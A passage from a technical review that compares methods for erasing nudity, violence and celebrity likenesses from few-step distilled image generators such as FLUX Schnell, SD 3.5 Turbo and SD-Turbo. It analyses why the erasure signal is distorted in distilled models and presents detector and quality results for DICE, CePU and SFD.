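Erasure by fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same edit disturbs Schnell's output more than Dev's. A four-step model also has few later steps to correct a bad prediction. This fits the quality losses on Turbo and Schnell. Sensitivity less clearly explains why nudity remains, since a well-aimed edit should have more effect on a sensitive model. It also can't explain why EraseAnything removed 68 percent of the unsafe images from Dev but only 50 percent from SCFM, because those two models are about equally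 sensitive.

### The direction that erasure pushes against

ESD trains the model to move its prediction in the direction opposite to the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. Early in training, the distance from the model's current prediction to the ESD target is (1 + η) times this difference, so any distortion in the difference directly distorts the training signal.

In an ordinary generator, training shapes the prompted and unprompted predictions together, but distillation builds guidance into only the prompted one. According to Ziv and Sharif, neither LADD nor SCFM trains the unprompted prediction directly. It still changes because the two predictions share weights.

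A baked-in scale can lengthen the direction ESD uses. In the toy example, the original model predicts 2 without the prompt and 5 with it, a difference of 3, so the ESD target is 2 − 3 = −1. A student with a baked-in scale of 3.5 predicts 12.5 with the prompt. If it still predicts 2 without the prompt, the difference is 10.5, which is 3.5 times as large, and the target is 2 − 10.5 = −8.5.

FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM take the guidance scale as an input, so the same comparison is possible on real models. When Ziv and Sharif raised the scale on Dev from 1 to 3.5, the length of the difference for "nudity" grew from 17.8 to 64.1, a factor of 3.6. When they raised it on SCFM from 1 to 5, the length grew from 18.6 to 90.2, a factor of 4.8. Both factors are close to what the toy arithmetic predicts, so guidance does increase the length.

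The direction is also rotated, which the toy example doesn't capture because multiplying a direction by 3.5 changes only its length. Ziv and Sharif used 1,000 noisy versions of real pictures to compare each student's direction for "nudity" with that of its full-length relative. The cosine was 0.64 for SCFM, 0.30 for Turbo and 0.07 for Schnell. A cosine of 0 means that two directions are perpendicular, so Schnell's direction is almost unrelated to Dev's.

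A small drift in the untrained, unprompted prediction could cause such a large rotation, because the difference between the two predictions is small compared with either one. The predictions' lengths are mostly between 650 and 800 in all the models, so the difference between Dev's two predictions, at 17.8, is only about 2.5 percent of either. Guidance seems to contribute little to the rotation. Raising the guidance scale on Dev from 1 to 3.5 increased the cosine between Dev's and Schnell's directions only from 0.055 to 0.068.

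The enlargement and the rotation may not be equally harmful. After ESD, the original toy model predicts −1, and guidance at sampling time takes this to −8.5, exactly the target that ESD sets for the student. The student's target is therefore correct, but its own prediction has to move from 12.5 to −8.5, a distance of 21. The original model's prediction has to move only from 5 to −1, because guidance makes the remaining change. A short training run may not move the student's prediction far enough, and a fragile model may be damaged more on the way.

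Ziv and Sharif tried to fix the problem by running the erasure at a guidance scale of 1, where the direction is short, but this made EraseAnything worse. The rate of unsafe images after erasure rose from 8.2 to 13.8 percent on Dev and from 16.3 to 26.3 percent on SCFM, while picture quality hardly changed. Dev also has an enlarged direction at its usual scale, yet ESD and EraseAnything both removed a larger share of nudity from it than from any other model. Ziv and Sharif call guidance a main contributor to the degraded direction. There is strong evidence that guidance affects the direction's length, but much weaker evidence that the extra length makes erasure fail.

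The next table compares the measurements with how well erasure worked. Turbo's sensitivity and length are relative to Large, and those of the two FLUX students are relative to Dev.

| Student | Sensitivity (latent / weights) | Cosine of direction | Length of direction | Removed by ESD | Removed by EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM | 1.0 / 1.1 | 0.64 | 1.4 times | 74% | 50% |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | 1.8 / 2.3 | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 times | 53% | 7% |
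| FLUX Schnell | 4.8 / 4.4 | 0.07 | 2 to 5 times | 24% | 32% |

ESD gets worse as sensitivity and rotation increase, which fits the diagnosis. EraseAnything doesn't follow this pattern, since it did better on Schnell than on Turbo. With only three students, and with sensitivity and rotation rising together, the data can't separate the two explanations. Ziv and Sharif describe the measurements as correlates of failed erasure, not a full causal account. The comparison for Schnell is especially uncertain because Dev may not be its teacher, and some of the rotation may reflect the difference between two separately trained models.

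Indirect evidence suggests that the trouble lies in computing the erasure on the student. When Ziv and Sharif trained an EraseAnything LoRA on the teacher and loaded it onto the student, the result was closer to the teacher's than when they erased the concept on the student directly. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that adapters for attributes such as age keep roughly their strength when moved from a slow model to its fast versions. Models therefore seem to represent concepts in much the same way after distillation, even though the difference between the student's two predictions no longer identifies those concepts reliably.

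Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain the failure differently in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They attribute the weakness of another family of erasure losses to a mismatch between the noise error these losses measure and the way a few-step model forms an image.

### How DICE works

DICE trains a LoRA on the finished student and needs neither the teacher nor any outside pictures. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses,

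total = erasure + λ₁ · attention + λ₂ · preservation,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

Ziv and Sharif kept ESD's erasure loss, with η = 1, despite the finding that its direction is distorted. They reasoned that erasure and speed don't conflict, so the direction could still be useful under better conditions. They changed the images used to compute it during training and limited how far it can move the model.

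The attention loss comes from EraseAnything. Each piece of text or image divides a total attention of 1 among all the pieces, including itself. The loss adds up the attention given to the word "nude", and training reduces that sum. Because the loss doesn't involve the difference between two predictions, it gives DICE an erasure signal that guidance can't distort in the same way. Blocking the word at generation time wouldn't be enough by itself, because Fan and colleagues found that this stops working when the wording of the prompt changes slightly.

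DICE changes how ESD makes its noisy training inputs. ESD runs the model part of the way from noise to picture. A four-step model passes through only a few noise levels, most of them high, and a one-step model provides only pure noise. At high noise, the heavily distilled students are also most sensitive, and the length of their erasure direction differs most from that of the full-length models. In DICE, the frozen student first generates a complete picture of the concept. Training then mixes that picture with fresh noise along a straight line, as in ordinary flow-matching training. The noise level σ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so low, middle and high levels are equally common.

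The preservation loss keeps the edited model close to the original. It often uses the flow-matching target, noise minus image, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports that EraseAnything's preservation loss does so. This target suits a full-length model, which was trained on it. A distilled student learned to match a different target, so the loss is above zero even before erasure and starts pulling the weights away from their distilled values. DICE instead penalises the squared distance between the velocities of the edited student and a frozen copy of the original student. This loss starts at zero and grows only as erasure changes the model.

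In the published formula, the preservation loss uses the same concept prompt as the erasure loss, so it also limits how far the erasure goes. In the toy case, the erasure loss pulls the prompted prediction towards −8.5, while the preservation loss holds it at 12.5. If the two losses had equal weight and nothing else acted on the prediction, it would settle halfway, at 2. That is the unprompted prediction, so the concept's name would no longer have any effect. DICE therefore aims for a milder change than ESD, which is useful in a model that works poorly after large changes.

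Training takes 100 updates, or about five minutes on one H100 graphics card. The LoRA has rank 256 and covers the attention layers for both text and image.

### Results on the three students

The table compares DICE with whichever earlier method left the lowest NudeNet rate on each student. Detector figures are percentages.

| Student and method | NudeNet, images | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker, images | SD-Checker, any of five | HPSv2, four steps | HPSv2, one step |
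|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo, no erasure | 32.3 | 58.7 | 66.5 | 86.7 | 0.2874 | 0.2551 |
| Turbo, ESD | 15.0 | 37.0 | 56.9 | 82.1 | 0.2845 | 0.2467 |
| Turbo, DICE | 3.2 | 12.3 | 43.1 | 75.3 | 0.2830 | 0.2425 |
| Schnell, no erasure | 23.5 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 80.2 | 0.2909 | 0.2886 |
| Schnell, EraseAnything | 16.1 | 41.5 | 52.6 | 81.2 | 0.2889 | 0.2859 |
| Schnell, DICE | 4.6 | 17.0 | 26.9 | 56.8 | 0.2887 | 0.2838 |
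| SCFM, no erasure | 32.8 | 63.9 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 0.2781 | 0.2202 |
| SCFM, ESD | 8.4 | 25.9 | 46.3 | 74.0 | 0.2784 | 0.2184 |
| SCFM, DICE | 5.3 | 18.9 | 42.2 | 75.9 | 0.2774 | 0.2194 |

DICE cut the number of unsafe images detected by NudeNet by 90 percent for Turbo, 81 percent for Schnell and 84 percent for SCFM. Turbo with DICE has a lower rate of unsafe images than Large with ESD, whose rate is 8.2 percent, and SCFM with DICE is slightly below Dev with ESD, whose rate is 5.7 percent. On SD-Checker, however, Turbo and SCFM with DICE have higher rates than their teachers with ESD.

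DICE helps most on the heavily distilled students, as expected from the diagnosis. Its advantage over plain ESD is much smaller on SCFM, where ESD has a slightly lower any-of-five rate on SD-Checker. On the milder I2P prompts, NudeNet flags 1.8 percent of SCFM's images with either method. For Turbo, the rate is 1.2 percent with DICE and 1.8 percent with ESD, and for Schnell it is 1.3 percent with DICE and 2.7 percent with ESD.

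Quality drops only slightly for the two FLUX students at four steps. Turbo loses 0.0044, somewhat more than the gap between Turbo and its teacher, and 0.0126 at one step. Ziv and Sharif also generated 30,000 pictures from everyday captions and computed FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. FID improved slightly for all three students, but the pictures matched their captions slightly less well. On SCFM, ESD again did better than DICE, with an FID of 20.7 compared with 25.6.

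Ziv and Sharif tested DICE only on students, so its advantage might come from its fit to few-step models, or DICE might be a stronger erasure method that would also beat ESD on Large and Dev. Their ablations, in which they replaced one component of DICE at a time, help somewhat to distinguish these explanations. Each cell gives the NudeNet rate and the four-step HPSv2 score.

| Student | Full DICE | Inputs from the student's own sampling | Preservation against the flow-matching target |
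|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Turbo | 3.2%, 0.2830 | 2.7%, 0.2652 | 12.5%, 0.2772 |
| FLUX Schnell | 4.6%, 0.2887 | 8.0%, 0.2794 | 10.3%, 0.2884 |
| FLUX SCFM | 5.3%, 0.2774 | 1.3%, 0.2650 | 6.0%, 0.2753 |

Measuring preservation against the frozen student makes a large difference on Turbo and Schnell but very little difference on SCFM. This is consistent with the idea that heavy distillation moves a model further from the flow-matching target. It may also partly explain EraseAnything's failure on Turbo.

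The straight-line inputs mainly protect picture quality. Without them, Turbo and SCFM produce even less nudity, but the pictures are visibly worse, and a damaged picture is less likely to trigger a detector. The straight-line inputs improved both safety and quality only on Schnell. Fragility doesn't easily explain SCFM's quality loss without them, because SCFM is no more sensitive than its teacher. Ziv and Sharif didn't remove the attention loss, so its contribution to the result is unknown.

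DICE also reduces violent content, though less thoroughly. The share of images that the Q16 detector flagged fell from 56.4 to 22.2 percent on Turbo, from 59.7 to 31.7 on Schnell and from 59.7 to 37.8 on SCFM. EraseAnything, the best earlier method on all three models, left 43.2, 35.6 and 50.5 percent. Erasing violence reduced Turbo's quality by 0.0128, about three times as much as erasing nudity did. Violence covers many different scenes, so a method that works from one prompt and one word may erase it less effectively.

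A good deal of unsafe content remains after DICE, even for nudity. SD-Checker flags 27 to 43 percent of images from the DICE versions on explicit prompts. Some of these are probably only suggestive, but nobody has checked by eye how many. Prompts optimised to get round the erasure produced nudity in 12 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the student and the attack, although DICE resisted these attacks better than the other methods tested. Ziv and Sharif advise treating erasure as one component of a broader safety system, not as a guarantee.

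DICE's developers describe it as, to their knowledge, the first erasure method tailored to few-step models. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had published an erasure method that they developed for flow-matching models in general but tested on the few-step model Schnell. Their method evaluates only the finished picture, trains through all the generation steps at once and switches off neurons instead of adjusting weights. In their own test, it cut the nudity rate from 64 to 4 percent. Nobody has run the two methods on the same prompts with the same detector. DICE's published comparison also leaves out newer erasure methods for flow-matching models, such as *FlowErase-RL* and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026). A comparison with *FlowErase-OPD* would be interesting because it trains a model on its own sampling path, which DICE deliberately avoids.

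## DreamShaper-LCM and SD-Turbo: erasure by preference training

DICE keeps ESD's loss and changes the conditions under which it runs. Patel and colleagues replaced the loss in their method, CePU (Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning), which trains an already distilled student on pairs of images, one with the unwanted content and one without. They tested it on three fast models from the older Stable Diffusion family.

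Two of the three models are community variants that someone later distilled. A developer known as Lykon fine-tuned DreamShaper, a model for art and anime, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Lykon, *Dreamshaper 8*). Lykon's *dreamshaper-8-lcm* (2023) is the few-step version, DreamShaper-V8-LCM. The inventors of latent consistency models distilled DreamShaper-V7-LCM from an earlier DreamShaper. According to their model card, *Latent Consistency Models*, training took 4,000 updates, or about 32 hours on one A100 graphics card. According to Stability AI's *SD-Turbo Model Card*, the company distilled the third model, SD-Turbo, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the adversarial method ADD, and the model generates an image in one to four steps without separate guidance.

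A safer source model does not help people who already use one of these students. Visualignment, for example, offers a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with added safety training, but SD-Turbo was distilled from the original.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

Preference training was developed to make models produce what people prefer. In the older approach, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs, then use reinforcement learning to raise the generator's score. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), this training is unstable, needs fresh samples for every update, and can let the generator exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the generator directly on the pairs.

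Applied literally to an image generator, DPO would have to compare whole paths from noise to picture. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO avoids this, using a bound that needs only one noise level at a time and the ordinary denoising error. For each picture, the method computes

Δ = error of the model in training − error of a frozen copy.

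A negative Δ means that the model has become better at reconstructing that picture. The loss is

−log sigmoid(−β × (Δ safe − Δ unsafe)),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a fixed factor. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 4 on both pictures. At the start of training both Δs are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model's error then falls to 3 on the safe picture and rises to 6 on the unsafe one, the Δs are −1 and 2, and with β = 1 the loss drops to 0.05.

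Preference training for erasure pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe image and an unsafe one. Given the prompt "a joyful unclad person dancing", the model learns to favour the clothed dancer over the naked one. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) introduced this use of preference training under the name DUO. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first called SafetyDPO, applied the idea to many harmful concepts at once, using a synthetic dataset of harmful and safe pairs and a LoRA for each safety-related concept.

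The pairs should differ only in the unwanted content, since otherwise the model may also learn to avoid the background or the pose. Patel and colleagues follow DUO in making them. The student generates a nude picture, they add noise up to 60 percent of the full schedule, and the student then removes the noise with the nudity word deleted from the prompt. Enough of the layout remains for the new picture to show much the same scene with clothes on. They use 800 prompt pairs for nudity and 64 for each celebrity.

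The loss depends only on the gap between the two Δs, so it can stay the same even when the model gets much worse at both pictures. In the example, errors of 9 and 12 would give the same loss of 0.05 as errors of 3 and 6. Preference training for erasure therefore usually needs an additional way to protect harmless output.

### Why the noise error can mislead

Diffusion-DPO measures how well a network predicts the noise in a picture. For an ordinary generator this is as good as measuring how well it predicts the picture. Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion mix the two as

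mixture = √α · picture + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the picture. Patel and colleagues' Lemma 1 says that the squared error of this estimate is always (1 − α)/α times the squared error of the noise prediction, so reducing one reduces the other.

A consistency model need not output this estimate. Its output is

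c_skip × mixture + c_out × estimate,

with two coefficients that depend on the noise level. Lemma 1 carries over only if c_skip is 0 and c_out is 1.

A loss based on noise error can treat two networks as equally good even when one produces much less accurate outputs. For example, if a picture is the single number 2, the noise is 1 and α is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If one network predicts 0.8 for the noise and another predicts 1.2, both have a squared noise error of 0.04. Their estimates of the picture are 2.15 and 1.85, equally far from 2. With both coefficients set to 0.5, each output is the average of the mixture and the network's estimate. The outputs are then 2.175 and 2.025, and the first has 49 times the squared error of the second.

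The coefficients of 0.5 exaggerate the problem, however. In the published code for latent consistency models, c_skip is already below 0.00001 at step 20 of 1,000, and c_out is almost exactly 1. CePU's training draws its noisier input from step 20 upwards, so Lemma 1 should hold almost perfectly there for the DreamShaper students. SD-Turbo isn't a consistency model, so the altered output formula is a poor explanation for weak erasure on these three students.

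Patel and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the coefficients. They tried a loss based directly on the picture error, and their sample images from SD-Turbo show that it erased poorly too. Such a loss treats each noise level separately, but a few-step student works because its predictions from different noise levels agree. Neither the noise error nor the picture error rewards this agreement. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports a related difficulty on SDXL-Turbo, where a method usually tuned over 50 to 100 steps suppressed concepts poorly when it had only one to four.

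### From picture error to CePU

CePU starts from the picture error and splits it up. Take a series of noise levels from zero up to the current one. At zero noise the student simply returns its input, the true picture. The error at the current level must then equal the sum of the differences between the student's predictions at neighbouring levels. With two differences, a and b, the squared error is

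(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

The squares a² and b² each involve one pair of neighbouring levels, so training can pick a pair at random and compute its square. Cross terms such as 2ab link different parts of the path, and their number grows with the square of the number of levels. CePU drops these terms, so its preference loss replaces the noise error with the squared difference between two neighbouring predictions, again relative to the frozen student.

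Patel and colleagues give an example in which dropping the cross terms reverses the sign of the reward. The differences are 1 and −1 for the student in training, and 0 and 1 for the frozen copy. The first pair adds up to 0, so the student in training predicts the picture perfectly, while the frozen copy is off by 1, and the correct reward is positive. But the squares alone add up to 2 for the student in training and 1 for the frozen copy, so CePU's reward is negative. The signs are sure to agree only when the cross terms are small enough. Patel and colleagues therefore call the reward a heuristic surrogate and claim no guarantee of convergence or optimality.

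The approximation is better justified for the safe picture in each pair than for the unsafe one. The sum of squares, multiplied by the number of levels, is an upper limit on the squared picture error, so lowering the sum for the safe picture limits the student's error on that picture. Raising it for the unsafe picture doesn't guarantee a larger error, because the differences can grow and still cancel. Experiments are needed to show whether the student actually loses the ability to produce the unsafe picture.

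In each update, CePU adds the same noise to a picture at two levels, 20 steps apart on the 1,000-step schedule. It trains only the prediction at the higher level, using the prediction at the lower level as a fixed target. A retention term uses the safe picture with the safe prompt and penalises the student when its prediction drifts from the frozen student's. This term has a weight of 10 for nudity and 100 for celebrities. CePU trains a rank-32 LoRA for 500 updates, which takes about 15 minutes on one A5000. The LoRA leaves out the cross-attention layers so that the erasure depends less on the exact wording of a prompt.

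### Nudity

Patel and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in pictures generated from six prompt sets, including I2P and several collections of prompts written to defeat protections. One picture can add several detections, so the counts can't be read as the share of pictures that were unsafe. The researchers measured side effects on 1,000 harmless prompts, using LPIPS and the CLIP score. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Here it compares pictures made before and after erasure, and 0 means no change. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

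In the table, DPO stands for plain Diffusion-DPO. PSO is a preference method for few-step models and was not designed for erasure. CA and FADE fine-tune the weights without a preference loss, and FADE includes a term to protect neighbouring concepts.

| Method | V8-LCM, detections | LPIPS | CLIP | SD-Turbo, detections | LPIPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3,120 | 0 | 0.306 | 876 | 0 | 0.313 |
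| UCE | 922 | 0.192 | 0.308 | 533 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
| ESD-u | 648 | 0.274 | 0.292 | 33 | 0.479 | 0.259 |
| CA | 152 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 633 | 0.338 | 0.313 |
| FADE | 57 | 0.413 | 0.286 | 147 | 0.110 | 0.312 |
| DPO | 260 | 0.077 | 0.304 | 60 | 0.157 | 0.310 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.054 | 0.304 | 98 | 0.084 | 0.312 |
| PSO | 158 | 0.107 | 0.302 | 143 | 0.090 | 0.312 |
| SafetyDPO | 217 | 0.101 | 0.303 | 16 | 0.137 | 0.310 |
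| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 0.304 | 6 | 0.079 | 0.312 |

CePU removed 96 percent of the detections on DreamShaper-V8-LCM and 99 percent on SD-Turbo. On DreamShaper, FADE removed even more and CA removed about as many, but by LPIPS FADE changed harmless pictures about five times as much as CePU did, and CA four times as much. LPIPS measures how much a picture changed, not whether it got worse, but the CLIP scores suggest real damage in these cases because the pictures also match their prompts less well. The worst example is ESD-u on SD-Turbo, which left only 33 detections but lowered the CLIP score from 0.313 to 0.259. None of FADE, CA and ESD-u did well on both models.

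The older preference methods did much better than the argument about mismatched losses suggests. Plain DPO removed 92 percent of the detections on DreamShaper and 93 percent on SD-Turbo, and SafetyDPO removed 98 percent on SD-Turbo. CePU's main advantage is a better tradeoff between erasure and side effects.

That comparison depends on β. A larger β makes the edit gentler, partly because Patel and colleagues reduce the learning rate in proportion. The table shows CePU at β = 500 and the other preference methods at β = 100. At β = 100, CePU leaves only 61 detections on DreamShaper, but its LPIPS of 0.135 is higher than that of any other preference method. Comparing methods at a similar amount of change is fairer, and CePU still leaves fewer detections. With β = 1,000, it leaves 225 on DreamShaper at an LPIPS of 0.035, while DUO leaves 301 at 0.054. On SD-Turbo, at an LPIPS of about 0.04, CePU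 leaves 66 and SafetyDPO leaves 311.

Part of this advantage may come from the retention term rather than the new reward. Patel and colleagues varied the term's weight within CePU, but they report no test of plain DPO with the same term. They also chose the term's weight for nudity using results on I2P, one of the six test sets.

On DreamShaper-V7-LCM, CePU cut detections from 2,554 to 202 with very little change to harmless pictures (an LPIPS of 0.033). PSO cut them to 120 but changed harmless pictures more (0.065). With β = 250, CePU roughly matched PSO, with 114 detections and an LPIPS of 0.060.

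The attack prompts came from earlier collections, and nobody optimised them against the edited students. The six remaining detections on SD-Turbo are therefore weak evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker. The DICE versions still generated some nudity when given optimised prompts.

### Celebrities

For the identity tests, Patel and colleagues erased Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt and ran a celebrity recogniser on 64 new pictures of the target. To check whether the erasure affected other celebrities, they made 64 pictures each of Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson, Bradley Cooper and Jake Gyllenhaal. Each cell gives the percentage of target pictures in which the recogniser found the target, then the percentage of the other pictures in which it identified the correct person.

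| Method | V8-LCM, Jolie | V8-LCM, Pitt | V7-LCM, Jolie | V7-LCM, Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 60.9 / 68.0 | 57.8 / 68.0 | 79.7 / 69.1 | 62.5 / 69.1 |
| ESD-x | 0 / 20.3 | 0 / 21.1 | 0 / 26.2 | 0 / 35.2 |
| FADE | 0 / 23.0 | 0 / 40.2 | 0 / 43.4 | 0 / 48.4 |
| SafetyDPO | 0 / 32.8 | 1.6 / 46.9 | 34.4 / 54.3 | 18.8 / 55.9 |
| CePU | 0 / 55.1 | 0 / 58.6 | 18.8 / 49.6 | 7.8 / 57.0 |

On V8-LCM, CePU removed both targets completely and kept more of the other celebrities than any other method tested. On V7-LCM, the recogniser still found Jolie in 12 of 64 pictures and Pitt in 5. FADE removed both from V7-LCM and kept only somewhat fewer of the others, so users might reasonably prefer it when they need a person gone from that model. A smaller β makes CePU more thorough but makes the other celebrities much less recognisable. With β at 250, Jolie remained in 2 of 64 pictures, but recognition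 of the four others fell to 29 percent.

Even at the gentler setting, erasing Jolie from V7-LCM reduced recognition of the others from 69 to 50 percent, though they weren't meant to be erased. CePU's LPIPS in this case was only 0.018, but that score doesn't reflect the loss because Patel and colleagues computed LPIPS on prompts that name no one, such as "a woman."

The likely reason is that the retention term covered only such anonymous prompts. The object experiments on V8-LCM support this, because their retention term included the things to keep. Objects have no natural "safe" counterpart (it isn't clear what should replace a church, for example), so Patel and colleagues dropped the safe half of the preference loss. Over ten object classes, CePU cut recognition of the erased class from 64 percent to zero, while recognition of the other nine fell only from 62.2 to 60.9 percent. When it erased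 German Shepherds, recognition of five similar dog breeds fell from 79.0 to 77.8 percent. A developer who wants to remove one person should therefore probably include pictures of other people, with their names, in the retention term, though nobody has tested this with CePU.

### How much comes from the source model

Before any erasure, DreamShaper-V8-LCM had 3.6 times as many detections as SD-Turbo. One obvious explanation is the training data, since SD-Turbo descends from the Stable Diffusion 2 line, which was trained on filtered data, while DreamShaper descends from the earlier version 1.5.

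The I2P counts weaken this explanation. Patel and colleagues also ran NudeNet on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on a student they distilled from it, mainly to compare erasure before and after distillation.

| Model, without erasure | Detections on I2P |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 291 |
| Few-step student of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 290 |
| SD-Turbo | 308 |
| DreamShaper-V7-LCM | 577 |
| DreamShaper-V8-LCM | 744 |

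On these prompts, SD-Turbo is no safer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, despite the filtered data behind it. Consistency distillation alone barely changed the number of detections for version 1.5, whereas Ziv and Sharif found increases for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 with more explicit prompts. The DreamShaper students have two to two and a half times as many detections as the model DreamShaper started from. The most plausible cause is Lykon's fine-tuning, which adapted the model to a kind of art in which nudity may be more common. Distillation may also have contributed, since Patel and colleagues found more detections for V8-LCM than for the full-length DreamShaper 8.

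Most of the overall gap between V8-LCM and SD-Turbo comes from the two sets of MMA-Diffusion attack prompts, which produced 1,792 detections for V8-LCM and 235 for SD-Turbo. Filtered data could explain part of this, but Stable Diffusion 2 also has a different text encoder, and prompts tuned to mislead one encoder may work less well on another. SD-Turbo is also a weaker model, which Stability AI warns may not draw faces and people properly, and Patel and colleagues ran it with a sampler made for consistency models. Without counts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the same prompts, nobody can separate the teacher's influence from these other causes.

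Most of the detections that remained after CePU came from the same attack prompts. Of the 130 left on V8-LCM, 112 came from the MMA-Diffusion sets and 4 from I2P.

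## Erasing a concept before or during distillation

DICE and CePU both repair the student after distillation. A developer who still has the teacher can instead erase the concept from the teacher before distilling, or erase and distil in one training run. Erasing first seems natural, because a student that only copies its teacher should not learn to draw what the teacher no longer draws. Two groups have tested this on text-to-image generators, with different results.

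### Distilling an erased teacher

Ziv and Sharif erased nudity from FLUX Dev with EraseAnything, which cut the model's NudeNet rate on the 1,000 explicit prompts from 25.6 to 8.2 percent. They then distilled the erased model into a four-step student with SCFM. The student was less safe than both its erased teacher and an ordinary FLUX SCFM with the teacher's erasure LoRA loaded onto it. They published the student's rate only in a bar chart. They did not run the test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because the adversarial distillation behind Turbo needs too much computing power.

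Patel and colleagues ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the erasure survived distillation. They erased nudity from the full-length model with the preference method DUO and then distilled it into a latent consistency model. For comparison, they distilled the original model first and then erased nudity from the student with CePU. The table gives the number of NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts and the CLIP score.

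| Model | Detections | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 291 | 0.3166 |
| Erased with DUO | 21 | 0.3127 |
| Erased with DUO, then distilled | 20 | 0.3026 |
| Distilled, no erasure | 290 | 0.3024 |
| Distilled, then erased with CePU | 19 | 0.3023 |

The order made practically no difference. Most of the loss in CLIP score came from distillation, which both routes include.

In both studies, erasing the teacher first had no clear advantage over applying a good method to the student. In the FLUX case, DICE brought the ordinary student down to 5.3 percent, below the erased teacher's 8.2 percent and therefore below the rate of the student distilled from that teacher. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the order from that of the method, because Ziv and Sharif did not erase the teacher with DICE.

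Results differ on whether the student inherits all of its teacher's erasure. Differences in the test prompts may explain part of this. The I2P prompts are mild, so a student could score well on them and still produce nudity when a user explicitly asks for it. Running the Stable Diffusion 1.5 students on the explicit prompts would be an easy way to test this explanation.

Distillation also raised the unsafe rate of the original FLUX Dev by 28 percent, but had no such effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The same relative increase would raise the erased FLUX teacher's rate from 8.2 to 10.5 percent. Just running the erased FLUX Dev at 16 steps instead of 50 raised its rate to 10.0 percent. So if a student is somewhat less safe than its erased teacher, that doesn't prove that distillation undid the erasure.

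The training data may also have contributed. Ziv and Sharif filtered the SCFM training set, which probably left few captions that mention nudity, so the student had few examples from which to learn the erased teacher's response to such prompts.

### The cost of each order

Patel and colleagues argue for erasing the concept directly from the student, mainly because this takes less compute. The table compares their erasure run with their own distillation run and two other distillation runs that they cite. GPU-hours are the number of graphics cards multiplied by the running time in hours. An A100 is faster than an A5000, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

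| Training run | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| CePU on a finished student | 1 A5000, 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Distillation of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by Patel and colleagues | 4 A5000s, 24 hours | 96 |
| Latent consistency distillation by its inventors | A100s | 32 |
| Distillation by Yin and colleagues | 72 A100s, 36 hours | 2,592 |

The distillation took almost 400 times as long as the erasure on the same type of card. This matters most to someone who already has a fast model and wants to remove something from it. A company that is about to distil its model anyway spends extra time only on the erasure, and DUO also takes at most about 15 minutes on a few-step model. To remove another concept later, the company must either repeat the distillation or edit the student.

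### Score Forgetting Distillation

*Score Forgetting Distillation* (SFD; Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) combines erasure and distillation in one training run, producing a one-step generator without using real images. It builds on Score identity Distillation, which, like DMD, uses an auxiliary network to model the student's current output. The student and the auxiliary network start from the teacher's weights, and the teacher stays frozen.

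The score in the name is the direction in which a noisy picture would have to change to become more probable for a given prompt. A denoising network's prediction can be converted into a score by simple rescaling. SFD compares the teacher's score for one prompt, a, with the student's score for another, b:

loss(a, b) = average of weight × (teacher's score for a − student's score for b)².

The average is over pictures that the student makes for prompt b, with noise added. For everything the student should keep, a and b are the same, and the loss is ordinary distillation. For the concept to be erased, b is that concept and a is a harmless substitute. To erase Brad Pitt, for example, Chen and colleagues compared the student's score for "brad pitt" with the teacher's score for "a middle aged man". The student thus learns to respond to the name with an anonymous man. The full objective is

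total = λ · loss(kept, kept) + μ · loss(substitute, erased),

where λ and μ set the balance between picture quality and erasure.

The student's score isn't directly available, so the auxiliary network estimates it by learning to denoise the student's pictures. Training alternates between the two networks. The estimate always lags a little behind the student, which biases the plain squared difference. Chen and colleagues therefore combine it with a second expression that had worked better in earlier distillation experiments. The two have the same average value when the auxiliary network is perfect.

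SFD also avoids a problem that Ziv and Sharif found in finished students, because it takes its target from the full-length teacher. In a finished student, the difference between prompted and unprompted predictions is distorted, which misdirects the erasure.

Chen and colleagues first tested SFD on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small pictures with ten classes each. On CIFAR-10, they replaced aeroplanes with automobiles. In the table, "erased" is the percentage of pictures generated for the erased class that a classifier did not recognise as that class. FID covers only the other classes, and lower is better. SalUn is an erasure method that changes only the weights most relevant to the concept.

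| Method | CIFAR-10, erased | CIFAR-10, FID | STL-10, erased | STL-10, FID | Network evaluations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 98.5 | 7.94 | 97.5 | 26.52 | 1,000 |
| ESD | 91.2 | 12.68 | 92.0 | 39.32 | 2,000 |
| SalUn | 99.96 | 11.25 | 99.3 | 20.78 | 2,000 |
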